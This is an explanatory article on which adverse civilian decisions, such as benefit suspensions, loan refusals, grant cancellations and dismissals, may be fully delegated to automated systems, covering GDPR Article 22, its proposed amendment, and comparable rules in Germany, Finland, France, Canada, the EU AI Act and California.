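# Which harmful decisions should never be fully delegated to AI in civilian life

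## What it means to hand a decision over completely

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, such as whether a household keeps a benefit, a bank grants a loan, or an insurer pays for an operation. Governments and companies have done this with simple programmed rules for decades, and they now also use statistical models and language models of the kind behind ChatGPT. Usually a person still has some part in the process. A decision is fully delegated when a system's output takes effect on someone without anyone judging the case first. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has a related concept, the solely automated decision, which a system makes without meaningful human involvement.

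Most of the argument concerns adverse decisions, which refuse, remove or reduce something a person has or asks for, or impose a burden. When a system wrongly refuses a claim, one household bears the loss, whereas the loss from a wrongly approved claim is spread thinly across taxpayers or shareholders.

### From data to consequence

These decisions follow much the same steps everywhere. An organisation holds data about a person, and a program turns the data into an output, often a risk score, which is a number that estimates how likely the person is to do or suffer something. The organisation then picks a threshold, the score at which the outcome changes, and decides what happens to people who cross it, such as a letter, an interview, a stopped payment or a night in a cell. The scoring is prediction, but the threshold and the consequence are choices. A fraud score of 0.8 stops a payment only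 if an official has decided that it should, and the same official could have chosen a phone call instead.

The middle step of this path can take very different forms, and a fixed rule is enough. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit, which claimants normally lose if they move abroad. The National Audit Office, in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), describes how HMRC looked for claimants who had left. The Home Office compared benefit records with airline passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The comparison applied that fixed threshold, with no learning or estimation. HMRC then immediately suspended the payments of the people named and wrote to ask them for proof of residence.

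In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a statistical model that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, to help officers choose between custody and rehabilitation. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes the model as a decision-support tool because officers kept the final say, but reports concerns that relying on it too much could make it the decision-maker in practice. The EDPS also notes that automated decision-making can run on predefined rules, without AI.

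A newer case involves a language model. In March 2025 Justin Fox, of the US government's cost-cutting team DOGE, was looking for grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship. He gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked whether each one related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), with an answer that began "Yes" or "No". The threshold was set by the words "at all", not by a number someone had chosen. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026), Fox never defined DEI for the model and did not know how it understood the term. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), 1,162 grants went through this process,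 all of which the agency's own staff had already marked as not applicable. Fox combined the answers with the staff's ratings of other grants into a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants, and DOGE then ended more than 1,400 grants in all.

### Why most of the people flagged can be innocent

Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. It runs a detector that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. Those sound like good figures. The 2,000 fraudulent claims yield 1,800 correct flags. The 98,000 honest claims yield 4,900 false positives, people wrongly flagged. So the detector flags 6,700 people, and the share of them who are honest is

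4,900 / (4,900 + 1,800) ≈ 73%.

The cause is the base rate, the share of fraud in the whole pool. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among the honest produces more flags than a high success rate among the fraudsters. If 20% of claims were fraudulent, the same detector would flag 18,000 fraudsters and 4,000 honest people, so only 18% of those flagged would be honest. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the people flagged are honest. The detector in the first example classifies 94.9% of claims correctly, while one that never flagged anyone would classify 98% correctly.

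Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a stricter setting flags only 1% of honest claims but catches only 60% of the fraud, the number of honest people flagged falls from 4,900 to 980, while the number of frauds missed rises from 200 to 800. Which setting is better depends on how bad it is to stop an honest family's money compared with paying a fraudster, and that can't be determined from data about fraud.

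HMRC's results were similar to those in the invented example. It suspended payments to 23,794 claimants in the autumn of 2025. The National Audit Office reports that by April 2026, HMRC had confirmed that 59% of them, roughly 14,000 people, were eligible and that 38% had fraudulent or incorrect claims. Some of the eligible claimants had booked a flight but never taken it, while others had flown out and come home by ferry.

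### Four places to put a person

What happens to the 4,900 depends on where, if anywhere, a person stands between the flag and the stopped payment.

In the simplest form of full delegation, the system decides alone, and all 4,900 lose their money. The agency's records would show 6,700 frauds prevented, because nobody would have checked the files and found otherwise.

The agency could instead require an official to sign off each output. A person who must act before each decision takes effect is called a human in the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares such a person to a gate, because the process yields no decision without the signature. On this account, a mandatory sign-off counts as being in the loop however routine it has become, but the official may sign without judging the case. Signing off 100,000 outputs at two minutes each takes about 3,300 hours, or two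 people's working year, and two minutes is hardly enough to test a flag after reading it. An official who signs everything makes no difference to the 4,900. The EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" for cases where people in effect follow the machine. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

A person can sign a decision without controlling it, as happened with the humanities grants. The termination notices went out under the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. He had asked DOGE to spare grants where the stated rationale showed no link to DEI, but DOGE refused. He also didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. Meaningful human review needs someone with the time, information, competence and authority to reach a different result, and McDonald lacked at least the information and the authority. The EDPS's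 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns these requirements into office practice with a cap on each reviewer's caseload, a written power to override, and a plain-language account of the system's reasoning.

Many organisations save resources by having people review only refusals or appeals, while approvals go straight through. What happens to the 4,900 honest claimants then depends on when the review takes place. If an official reads each of the 6,700 flagged files before any payment stops, the honest claimants are still paid while they wait, and a careful official can clear most of them. If an official reads a file only after the claimant appeals, the agency has fully delegated the original decision and added a way to correct it afterwards. Suppose one in five of the honest claimants appeals and every appeal succeeds. Then 980 people get their money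 back and 3,920 do not, though they were just as entitled to it.

HMRC's first rollout fell between these two. It suspended the payment, gave the claimant a month to send evidence, and ended the benefit of those who did not reply. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, since staff made each suspension by hand, following guidance. That may well be accurate in the narrow sense that a person carried out each suspension. But staff acted before the claimant had sent any evidence, and HMRC had dropped an earlier check of payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain, so they had little to judge beyond the flag. The flag still comes from travel data, but since March 2026 HMRC has restored the payroll check and given people a month to reply before it suspends payment.

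Lastly, a person can decide the claim and consult the system if it seems useful. The mark on the files of the 4,900 then has no effect by itself. The law may also give the official discretion to weigh circumstances instead of applying a fixed rule. This protects people from the detector's errors, but it exposes all claimants to the official's errors, including the 93,100 honest ones whom the detector would have passed. It is also expensive, because 100,000 claims at twenty minutes each keep about twenty people busy for a year. Officials can also come to defer to the system over time. Durham's officers formally made their own decisions, yet the EDPS reports that in practice they frequently followed the tool.

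Any of the four can also have a supervisor, which is a separate role. The system's decisions go through by default, but the supervisor, or human on the loop, can stop or redirect it. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. For example, someone is a switch if a payment stops on Friday unless they object, and a gate if nothing happens until they approve. A supervisor who can step in before Friday may still keep this month's claimants from losing the payment, while one who reads the logs at the end of the quarter can only help later claimants.

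Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared supervisor may protect people better than a perfunctory sign-off, and the example supports this. A clerk clearing files one by one might never learn that 73% of the flags are wrong, while a supervisor watching the totals would see it within weeks and could halt the whole operation. The EDPS checklist advises against deploying any system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm. By that standard, the detector is unfit to stop payments. It could still be a sensible way to choose whom to write to, since 27% of the people it flags are fraudulent, compared with 2% of all claimants.

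### What a mistake costs

The 4,900 errors would be more serious if the detector controlled something harder to give back than a weekly payment. Child Benefit is worth £27.05 a week for a first child, and HMRC backdated the payments it restored. Even so, in an exercise that began in August, it had cleared only 76% of the eligible claimants by mid-November. Some of them told newspapers about the stress of suddenly losing income, and back pay doesn't undo a missed rent payment.

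Livelihoods are harder to restore. Elizabeth Kadetsky, one of the scholars who sued over the humanities grants, alleges that the agency required a year's leave from a university post as a condition of a $60,000 award, which DOGE cancelled four weeks before it was due to start. A court can order the money paid, but it can't easily undo the disruption to a year planned around the award. Losses of liberty or health may be permanent. Nobody can return a month spent in custody, and a patient whose insurer refuses treatment may get worse during the appeal. Reversibility therefore depends on how quickly someone corrects the decision as well as on the kind of harm. The same wrongful refusal can be a nuisance if someone fixes it in two days but a disaster if that takes six months.

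### Why organisations delegate, and what changes when they do

The obvious reason to hand decisions over completely is volume. HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families and may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. The alternative it considered was asking everyone to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time. Cost is another reason. Based on its pilot, HMRC projected a return of £14 for every £1 spent, while the Treasury usually expects at least £3. Speed can also be a motive, though not always a good one. A DOGE official testified that the team moved quickly to keep government employees from "dragging their feet on cancellations".

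Consistency is the more principled reason for delegating. Two officials may treat identical claims differently, and so may one official at different times of day. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider greater consistency a more achievable benefit than reduced bias when an algorithm replaces the separate judgments of many people.

But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes. If officials wrongly stopped 5% of honest claims each month at random, about 46% of honest claimants would suffer at least one wrongful stop over a year, mostly just one or two. A system with the same error rate and unchanging data would wrongly stop the same 5% of claimants every month. HMRC's travel data had this kind of flaw. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and across the land border looked as if they had never returned, and they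 would have looked that way after every such trip.

The effect grows when several organisations share a system, which is common because, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), few can afford to build their own. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of creditworthy applicants, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same creditworthy applicant is about one in 3.2 million. If all five use the same model with the same threshold, the chance is one in twenty. Real lenders are never fully independent, so the true gap is smaller. Still, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found on standard test datasets that sharing training data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same individuals.

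Hedden and Raghavan think critics overrate this danger. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten go without whether employers use one algorithm or ninety. This argument relies on the number of jobs being fixed, and they grant that it fails where everyone above a set score succeeds. Benefits and much consumer credit work more like that, because one honest claimant can be paid without another losing out. Their other argument for a single system, that its faults may be easier to find and fix, applies better to these cases. Once HMRC saw what had gone wrong, it ran a simplified payroll check across the open cases and automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. If hundreds of officials had made those errors, each for different reasons, somebody would have had to reopen the files one at a time.

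## How the European right against solely automated decisions works

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is Europe's general rule on fully delegating decisions to machines, and it has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the decision affects them seriously enough. Most of the article deals with exceptions. It covers both companies and public bodies, and it doesn't list any kinds of decision that must stay with people, so the same test applies to decisions about mortgages and housing benefits.

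### One loan refusal, step by step

Suppose Ana applies to a bank for a loan of €8,000. The bank's software uses her income, account history and credit report to estimate a 12% chance that she will default. The bank lends only when that chance is below 10%, so the software sends her a refusal without any employee seeing her application.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A lender's refusal of credit is plainly a decision. It is less clear what counts as the decision when one company computes a credit score and another acts on it, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that the score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

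The processing was also solely automated, because nobody judged the case before the refusal took effect. Article 22 mentions profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, as one example of automated processing. A one-line rule that refused everyone under 21 would also count.

The remaining condition concerns the decision's effects. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or legal status, such as losing a benefit. Ana has no right to a loan, so her case depends on whether the refusal affects her to a similar degree. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the refusal of her €8,000 loan qualifies. It is less clear whether a shop's refusal to let her pay for €40 shoes in instalments would qualify.

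The refusal is therefore unlawful unless an exception covers it. The bank will probably rely on the exception for contracts, which allows a solely automated decision that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. In guidelines from February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a solely automated decision isn't necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. They accepted that volume can make automation necessary, and gave the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and uses software to discard the irrelevant ones. Suppose Ana's bank receives 40,000 applications a year and refuses 12,000. If an employee spent twenty minutes on each refusal, the work would take 4,000 hours a year, or two to three full-time jobs. A bank that can afford those employees will struggle to show that fully automated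 refusals are necessary.

Another exception covers decisions that an EU or national law authorises, provided the law also protects the people affected. Tax offices and benefits agencies can use this exception more easily than Ana's bank, which would need a statute that lets lenders make solely automated decisions. The last exception is explicit consent. The bank could add a tick-box to its form, but the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and Ana has little freedom if leaving the box empty means no loan. The bank would have a stronger case if it also offered a slower application through a branch.

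If the bank establishes that its process is necessary, the refusal stands, but Ana can state her view, contest the decision and have a person at the bank review it. She might write that the two missed payments on her credit report belong to someone with the same name. According to the guidelines, the reviewer must have the power to change the outcome and must consider everything relevant, including what she has added. She is entitled to a fresh review, though it may end in another refusal. The same safeguards apply if the bank relies on her consent. If a statute authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves suitable protection to that statute.

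Other articles of the GDPR require the bank to tell Ana that the decision is automated and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice ruled that this includes explaining how the company actually used a person's data. But Ana can get a human reviewer only after the refusal, and only if she asks, so under the exceptions Article 22 permits full delegation with correction afterwards. Most of the wrongly flagged claimants in the earlier benefits example lost out under that arrangement.

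A stricter rule applies to what the GDPR calls special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and trade union membership. A solely automated decision may use these only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and either way suitable safeguards must be in place. Ana's account history shows what she spends at the pharmacy and whether she pays union dues. If the bank's model has learned that either predicts default, the bank can't rely on the contract exception to use it. This applies even though nobody at the bank asked about her health, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the stricter protection also covers information from which others can infer something sensitive, such as the name of a person's partner.

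### From 1978 to the GDPR

The idea of restricting automated decisions dates back to the 1970s. In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed a French government project, SAFARI, to link files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to a commission of inquiry and then to the data protection law of January 1978. Its second article barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile, but public authorities and companies could use such a profile as long as it wasn't the only basis for their decision.

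The EU adopted the weaker version of the rule, which is limited to decisions based only on automated processing. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive required every member state to grant a right against such decisions when the processing evaluated "certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or performance at work. When the European Commission explained its proposal in 1992, it worried that a computer's result looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. This concern fairly describes automation bias, decades before most of the experiments on language models and risk scores. Yet the resulting rule covered only decisions made without a human, so it did not address human decision-makers who rely too heavily on a computer's result.

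Neither law saw much use. Lee Bygrave, a legal scholar at the University of Oslo, pointed out in 2001 that Article 15 applied only if a person met many conditions at once. The word "solely" excluded most cases in the 1980s and 1990s, because a clerk was usually involved. The directive also did not directly bind companies such as Ana's bank. Each country had to pass its own version, and some wrote a ban while others wrote a right to object. People could hardly invoke the right without knowing that a computer had made the decision, and few organisations had reason to tell them.

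The GDPR kept the structure of the earlier rule but no longer requires the processing to evaluate personal aspects, so it now covers a crude age limit. It also added the consent exception, the rule on sensitive data, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### A ban, or a right that someone must invoke

They did not settle whether the article bans these decisions or only gives Ana a right to object to them. Under a right to object, the bank may refuse people by machine and has to stop only for those who complain. If the article is a ban, the bank breaks the law with its first automated refusal, even if no one notices, unless an exception applies.

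The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR favours reading it as a right to object rather than a ban. The article is in the chapter on individual rights, and it begins with what a person "shall have the right" to do. By contrast, a directive on police data that the EU adopted on the same day explicitly requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them. This suggests that the legislators would have worded Article 22 as a prohibition if they had wanted one.

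But the exceptions make little sense if Article 22 is only a right to object. If automated refusals were lawful until somebody objected, the bank would have no reason to ask for Ana's explicit consent beforehand. A separate right to human intervention would also be odd, since a person who successfully objected to a machine's decision would presumably get a human one anyway. And people can't object to decisions they don't know about, which is the practical problem that made Article 15 fail. The data protection authorities treated Article 22 in their 2018 guidelines as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it, and the Court of Justice took the same view in the SCHUFA case.

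### What counts as a human being involved

The strength of a ban on solely automated decisions depends on how "solely" is defined. In its 2018 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities that has since become the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), wrote that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's output without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. A review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The Working Party also expects organisations to use the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of data to record how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage.

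Now suppose the bank assigns an employee, Marek, to confirm refusals. He reviews about fifty a day and spends ninety seconds on each. His screen shows the applicant's name, the estimated risk and two buttons. He has overridden the software four times this year. Under the guidelines, these refusals are almost certainly still solely automated decisions, because Marek doesn't see the data he would need to disagree.

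However, Ana gets a letter saying that the lending team has reviewed her application. She has no way to know about the ninety seconds or the two buttons. The evidence is in the bank's logs, and the bank's description of its process will stand unless a regulator or a court asks for the logs. HMRC described its Child Benefit suspensions in much the same way. Britain has since replaced Article 22 with a looser rule.

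The bank has a strong incentive to describe the process this way, because Article 22 does not apply at all if Marek's ninety-second review counts as human involvement. Ana would then have less protection under the article than if nobody had looked at her case. She would lose both the ban and the safeguards that come with its exceptions, including the right to have a person look at the case and the right to contest the outcome. She would keep the GDPR's general rights, such as seeing her data and having errors in it corrected.

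A less extreme version of Marek's case would be hard to classify. Suppose he has the whole file, spends six minutes on it and overrides 2% of refusals. The low override rate could mean that he rubber-stamps, or that the model is good and he rightly agrees with it. The guidelines give no minimum time or override rate, and it isn't obvious what a sensible one would be. Misjudging such cases can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine on Uber with Article 22.

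### The attempt to rewrite it

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to change the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The article had opened with a person's right, but the proposed text opened by saying that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. Such decisions would still be forbidden in all other cases, so the new wording might not have changed many outcomes in court. However, it removed the words about a right, which matter to anyone who has to write a complaint.

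The bigger change was to the contract exception. The Commission's wording, still visible in the Council of the EU's marked-up draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), made the exception available "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". For Ana's bank, this would make the 4,000 hours irrelevant. Having two idle employees who could review the refusals would no longer count against it.

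The EDPB and the EDPS responded with a joint opinion in February 2026. Their best-known objection was to a different part of the package, a change to the definition of personal data. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. That could have affected Article 22 indirectly, because the GDPR covers only personal data. Under the Commission's proposal, information would not have counted as personal data for any organisation that couldn't identify the person behind it. Ana's bank knows who she is, so it would still have been covered, but a scoring company that works on coded records without names might have been able to argue that it wasn't.

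The governments of the member states negotiate through the Council of the EU. Their first compromise, in February 2026, dropped the Commission's change to Article 22, which the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the Council's presidency, then held by Cyprus, put an amendment to Article 22 back in at the request of several governments. According to the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new version preserved both the prohibition with limited exceptions and the language of rights. The three exceptions stayed as they were in the GDPR.

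The looser reading of "necessary" remained in recital 38, part of the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. Under this recital, automation can count as necessary for a contract even if a human could also take the decision. The May draft adds that this possibility "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing" (the controller is the organisation responsible for the data, here the bank). It also states that organisations with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one.

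That last instruction in the recital narrows the comparison to one piece of software against another. Under the 2018 guidelines, the bank has to ask whether any less intrusive method would work, and having an employee read the file is an obvious candidate. Even if the existence of a human alternative doesn't rule out necessity, the bank would still need a positive reason to automate, perhaps speed or volume. A court could also decide that the word "necessary", which is unchanged in the article, means what the authorities have always taken it to mean.

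One small change of wording might instead narrow the contract exception. In the current Article 22, the exception applies if "the decision" is necessary for the contract. A bank can say that of any credit decision, since it can't lend without deciding to. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in both the May draft and the June draft mandate, requires "such processing" to be necessary. Read literally, this means the bank must justify the automation itself. But the governments may not have intended any difference, since it would be strange to tighten the article while loosening its recital.

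The June text never became the Council's position. Tar (2026), in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*, reported that it lacked enough support among the governments and came off the agenda of their ambassadors' meeting. That left the file to the incoming Irish presidency. Article 22 doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since the points the presidency had taken to the ambassadors earlier that month concerned trade secrets, cookie consent and the reporting of security incidents. An Irish compromise failed to win agreement on 7 October, and the ambassadors adopted a negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

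This mandate probably treats Article 22 as the June draft did, though this is not established. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the late changes as stronger protection for trade secrets and a future Commission report on the burden that the GDPR places on small companies. White goes through the mandate's GDPR amendments without mentioning automated decisions. That omission is consistent with an unchanged compromise but doesn't confirm it, because the wording could have changed during the four months of bargaining between the two texts. The June draft is therefore not a reliable source for the exact wording, which is in the mandate itself, Council document 14756/26.

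The European Parliament had no position when the Council adopted its mandate. Its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package, and Rudl reports that a common position is due in February. Negotiations can start only after that. In the meantime, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018, including the strict reading of "necessary".

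## Where other laws draw the line

Most other laws on automated decisions are more selective than Article 22. Germany, Finland and France look first at whether a decision requires judgment, while Canada's federal government looks first at how much harm it could do. The EU and California have also singled out particular decisions, such as dismissing workers. Britain now allows full delegation in most cases and relies on people being able to challenge decisions afterwards.

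### Decisions that leave nothing to weigh

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in effect since 2017, lets a public authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion if, for example, the law provides that it "may" order the owner of an illegal extension to demolish it, because an official then has to consider whether to do so. A margin of assessment is freedom in applying a vague standard, as when examiners grade an essay. A registration fee set by a published table involves neither, so software can charge it if a legal provision permits it.

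Neither accuracy nor the size of the loss matters under this test. Software that perfectly predicted which demolition orders officials would issue still couldn't issue one. It could set a €40,000 fee that follows from the table, but couldn't decide on a €50 grant that an official may award or withhold. The test also depends only on what the law leaves open, and the facts of a case can be uncertain even when the law is rigid. Whether a Child Benefit claimant has left Britain is a question of fact, so a test like Germany's would probably have let software make HMRC's suspensions, including the mistaken ones.

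Section 35a does not cover tax or social security, which produce a huge number of decisions and have their own procedural codes in Germany. Under those codes, an authority may fully automate a decision as long as nothing in the case gives a reason for an official to handle it. A tax return must include a field where taxpayers can write anything they think an official should look at, and filling it in takes the matter out of full automation. Taxpayers can therefore get a human involved before the decision is made, an option that Ana, the refused borrower, did not have.

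Under rules Finland rewrote in May 2023, an authority may automate a decision if it has judged beforehand that nothing in the matter calls for case-by-case consideration. It may also automate the rest of a matter once an official has considered the parts that do. For example, an official might judge whether an illness prevents someone from working, and software could then calculate the benefit and issue the decision. The software has to follow rules that people wrote beforehand, which excludes a model that derives its own rules from past cases. Anyone who disagrees with the outcome can generally have the authority reconsider it free of charge.

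The French Constitutional Council set a related limit in June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC. It upheld a law that let the administration make individual decisions by algorithm alone, partly because the algorithm could only apply rules and criteria the administration had defined in advance. But it held that the authority must understand the processing well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. The Council therefore concluded that a decision cannot be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

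French law bars full automation with a model that revises its own rules. An authority could still use machine learning if it trained a model once, checked it and then froze it, but it would have to explain each result. That may be the harder condition to meet with a complicated model. French law also rules out full automation if the explanation would disclose a protected secret, and an algorithm can't be the only basis for deciding an appeal.

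### Decisions that could do serious damage

Canada's federal departments follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which assigns every system to one of four impact levels. Level I effects are brief and reversible, and Level IV effects are irreversible and perpetual. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, the department must include specific points for human intervention during the process, and a person must make the final decision.

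A department finds the level by answering 65 questions about risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets the maximum score for each area. The last column below is for an invented system that refuses disability benefit claims.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
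| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 29 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 95 |

The hypothetical system scores 95 out of 169, or 56%. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50% and Level III up to 75%, so this is a Level III system and a person must make the final decision.

The department then answers 41 more questions about how it has managed the risks, such as by consulting people, checking data quality and keeping audit trails. These are worth up to 77 points. If the department earns at least 80% of them (62 points), it deducts 15% from the risk score. The score of 95 then falls to 80.75, or 48% of the maximum. This puts the system at Level II, where software may refuse the claims without anyone judging them. A well-managed system should make fewer mistakes, but a wrongful refusal is just as serious for the claimant. The deduction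 changes the requirement for human involvement only for systems that start just above the boundary, with roughly 87 to 99 points.

The score also measures more than severity. The impact questions, which cover rights, health, income and how long the effects last, are worth at most 52 points together, or 31%. A system that gets all of those points and the full 8 for the type of decision still needs about 27 more from the other areas to reach Level III. A learning algorithm that uses sensitive personal data will easily score those points, but a crude rule that uses a few harmless facts might not, however badly it hurts people. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must also choose the lowest-scoring option.

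Canada's rules reach further than Article 22 in one respect. They cover systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department that hires someone like Marek must therefore still complete the questionnaire. The older text of the directive is less clear about what he must do at Levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft revision, proposed that people review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and have the power to override it.

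### Decisions that the law names

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits. "Solely" refers here to the evidence, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it refers to the absence of a human. A police force therefore can't use AI to score residents as likely burglars based only on their debts, address and type of car, even if an inspector reads every score and decides independently. The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone whom objective, verifiable facts already link to a crime.

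The AI Act permits a longer list of AI uses but regulates them as "high-risk". They include screening job applicants, rating people's creditworthiness and deciding whether people get public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to build systems for these uses so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* presents this requirement as going beyond the GDPR.

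None of this generally requires a person to judge each case. A supervisor who watches the totals and can halt the system might satisfy Article 14. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act also applies only to systems that infer something from data, so HMRC's 12-week rule, which people wrote in full, would probably not count as AI.

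The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments have delayed the oversight duty for the uses on that list until December 2027. The ban on crime prediction still applies. The Council of the EU gave the amendments final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) dates their entry into force to 27 July.

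The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, including self-employed drivers and couriers. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their accounts, and any other decision that causes equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it makes no exception for contracts or consent. The platform must also give written reasons for the decision and review it if the worker asks.

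A directive binds companies only through national law. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and it isn't yet clear how many did. In August, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The main provisions of the Czech draft were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month late. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). If an algorithm closes a courier's account in a country without such a law, the courier generally can't enforce the directive against the platform and has to rely on Article 22.

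From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026; trade unions supported the bill and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system, a person must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output. The act doesn't define "primarily", so an employer who treats a productivity score as one factor among several may not need a reviewer at all.

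The corroboration can be thin, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output instead of consulting personnel files or interviewing witnesses. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) criticises this and cites an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore where a system tracked how long each worker's scanner sat idle. Amazon dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in about a year, from a full-time staff of about 2,500, and maintained that supervisors could override the system. Under SB 947, a reviewer could confirm a forty-minute gap in the scanner log and approve the dismissal without finding out that the conveyor belt had broken down.

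Workers can't sue under the act, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation, too little to deter a large employer. The rule on proof may matter more. Once the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor shows that an employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer has to prove that it complied or that it didn't primarily rely on the system. If an official takes up the case, the employer would therefore have to produce the kind of evidence that stayed in the logs of Ana's bank.

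SB 947 is narrower than its supporters first wanted. Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill that also covered hiring and promotion, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements", as HR Dive reports. The June version of SB 947 still covered "deactivation", the closing of a gig worker's account, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The final version requires human review only for discipline and termination, and its protections are for employees. California treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors, so the act probably leaves out the people the EU directive was written for.

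### Permission with safeguards

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed the default in Article 22. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the change into force on 5 February 2026, and earlier decisions stay under the old rules. If Ana's bank were British, it would no longer have to show that automation is necessary. It could refuse her by software as long as it told her about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) calls this a "permission but with safeguards regime".

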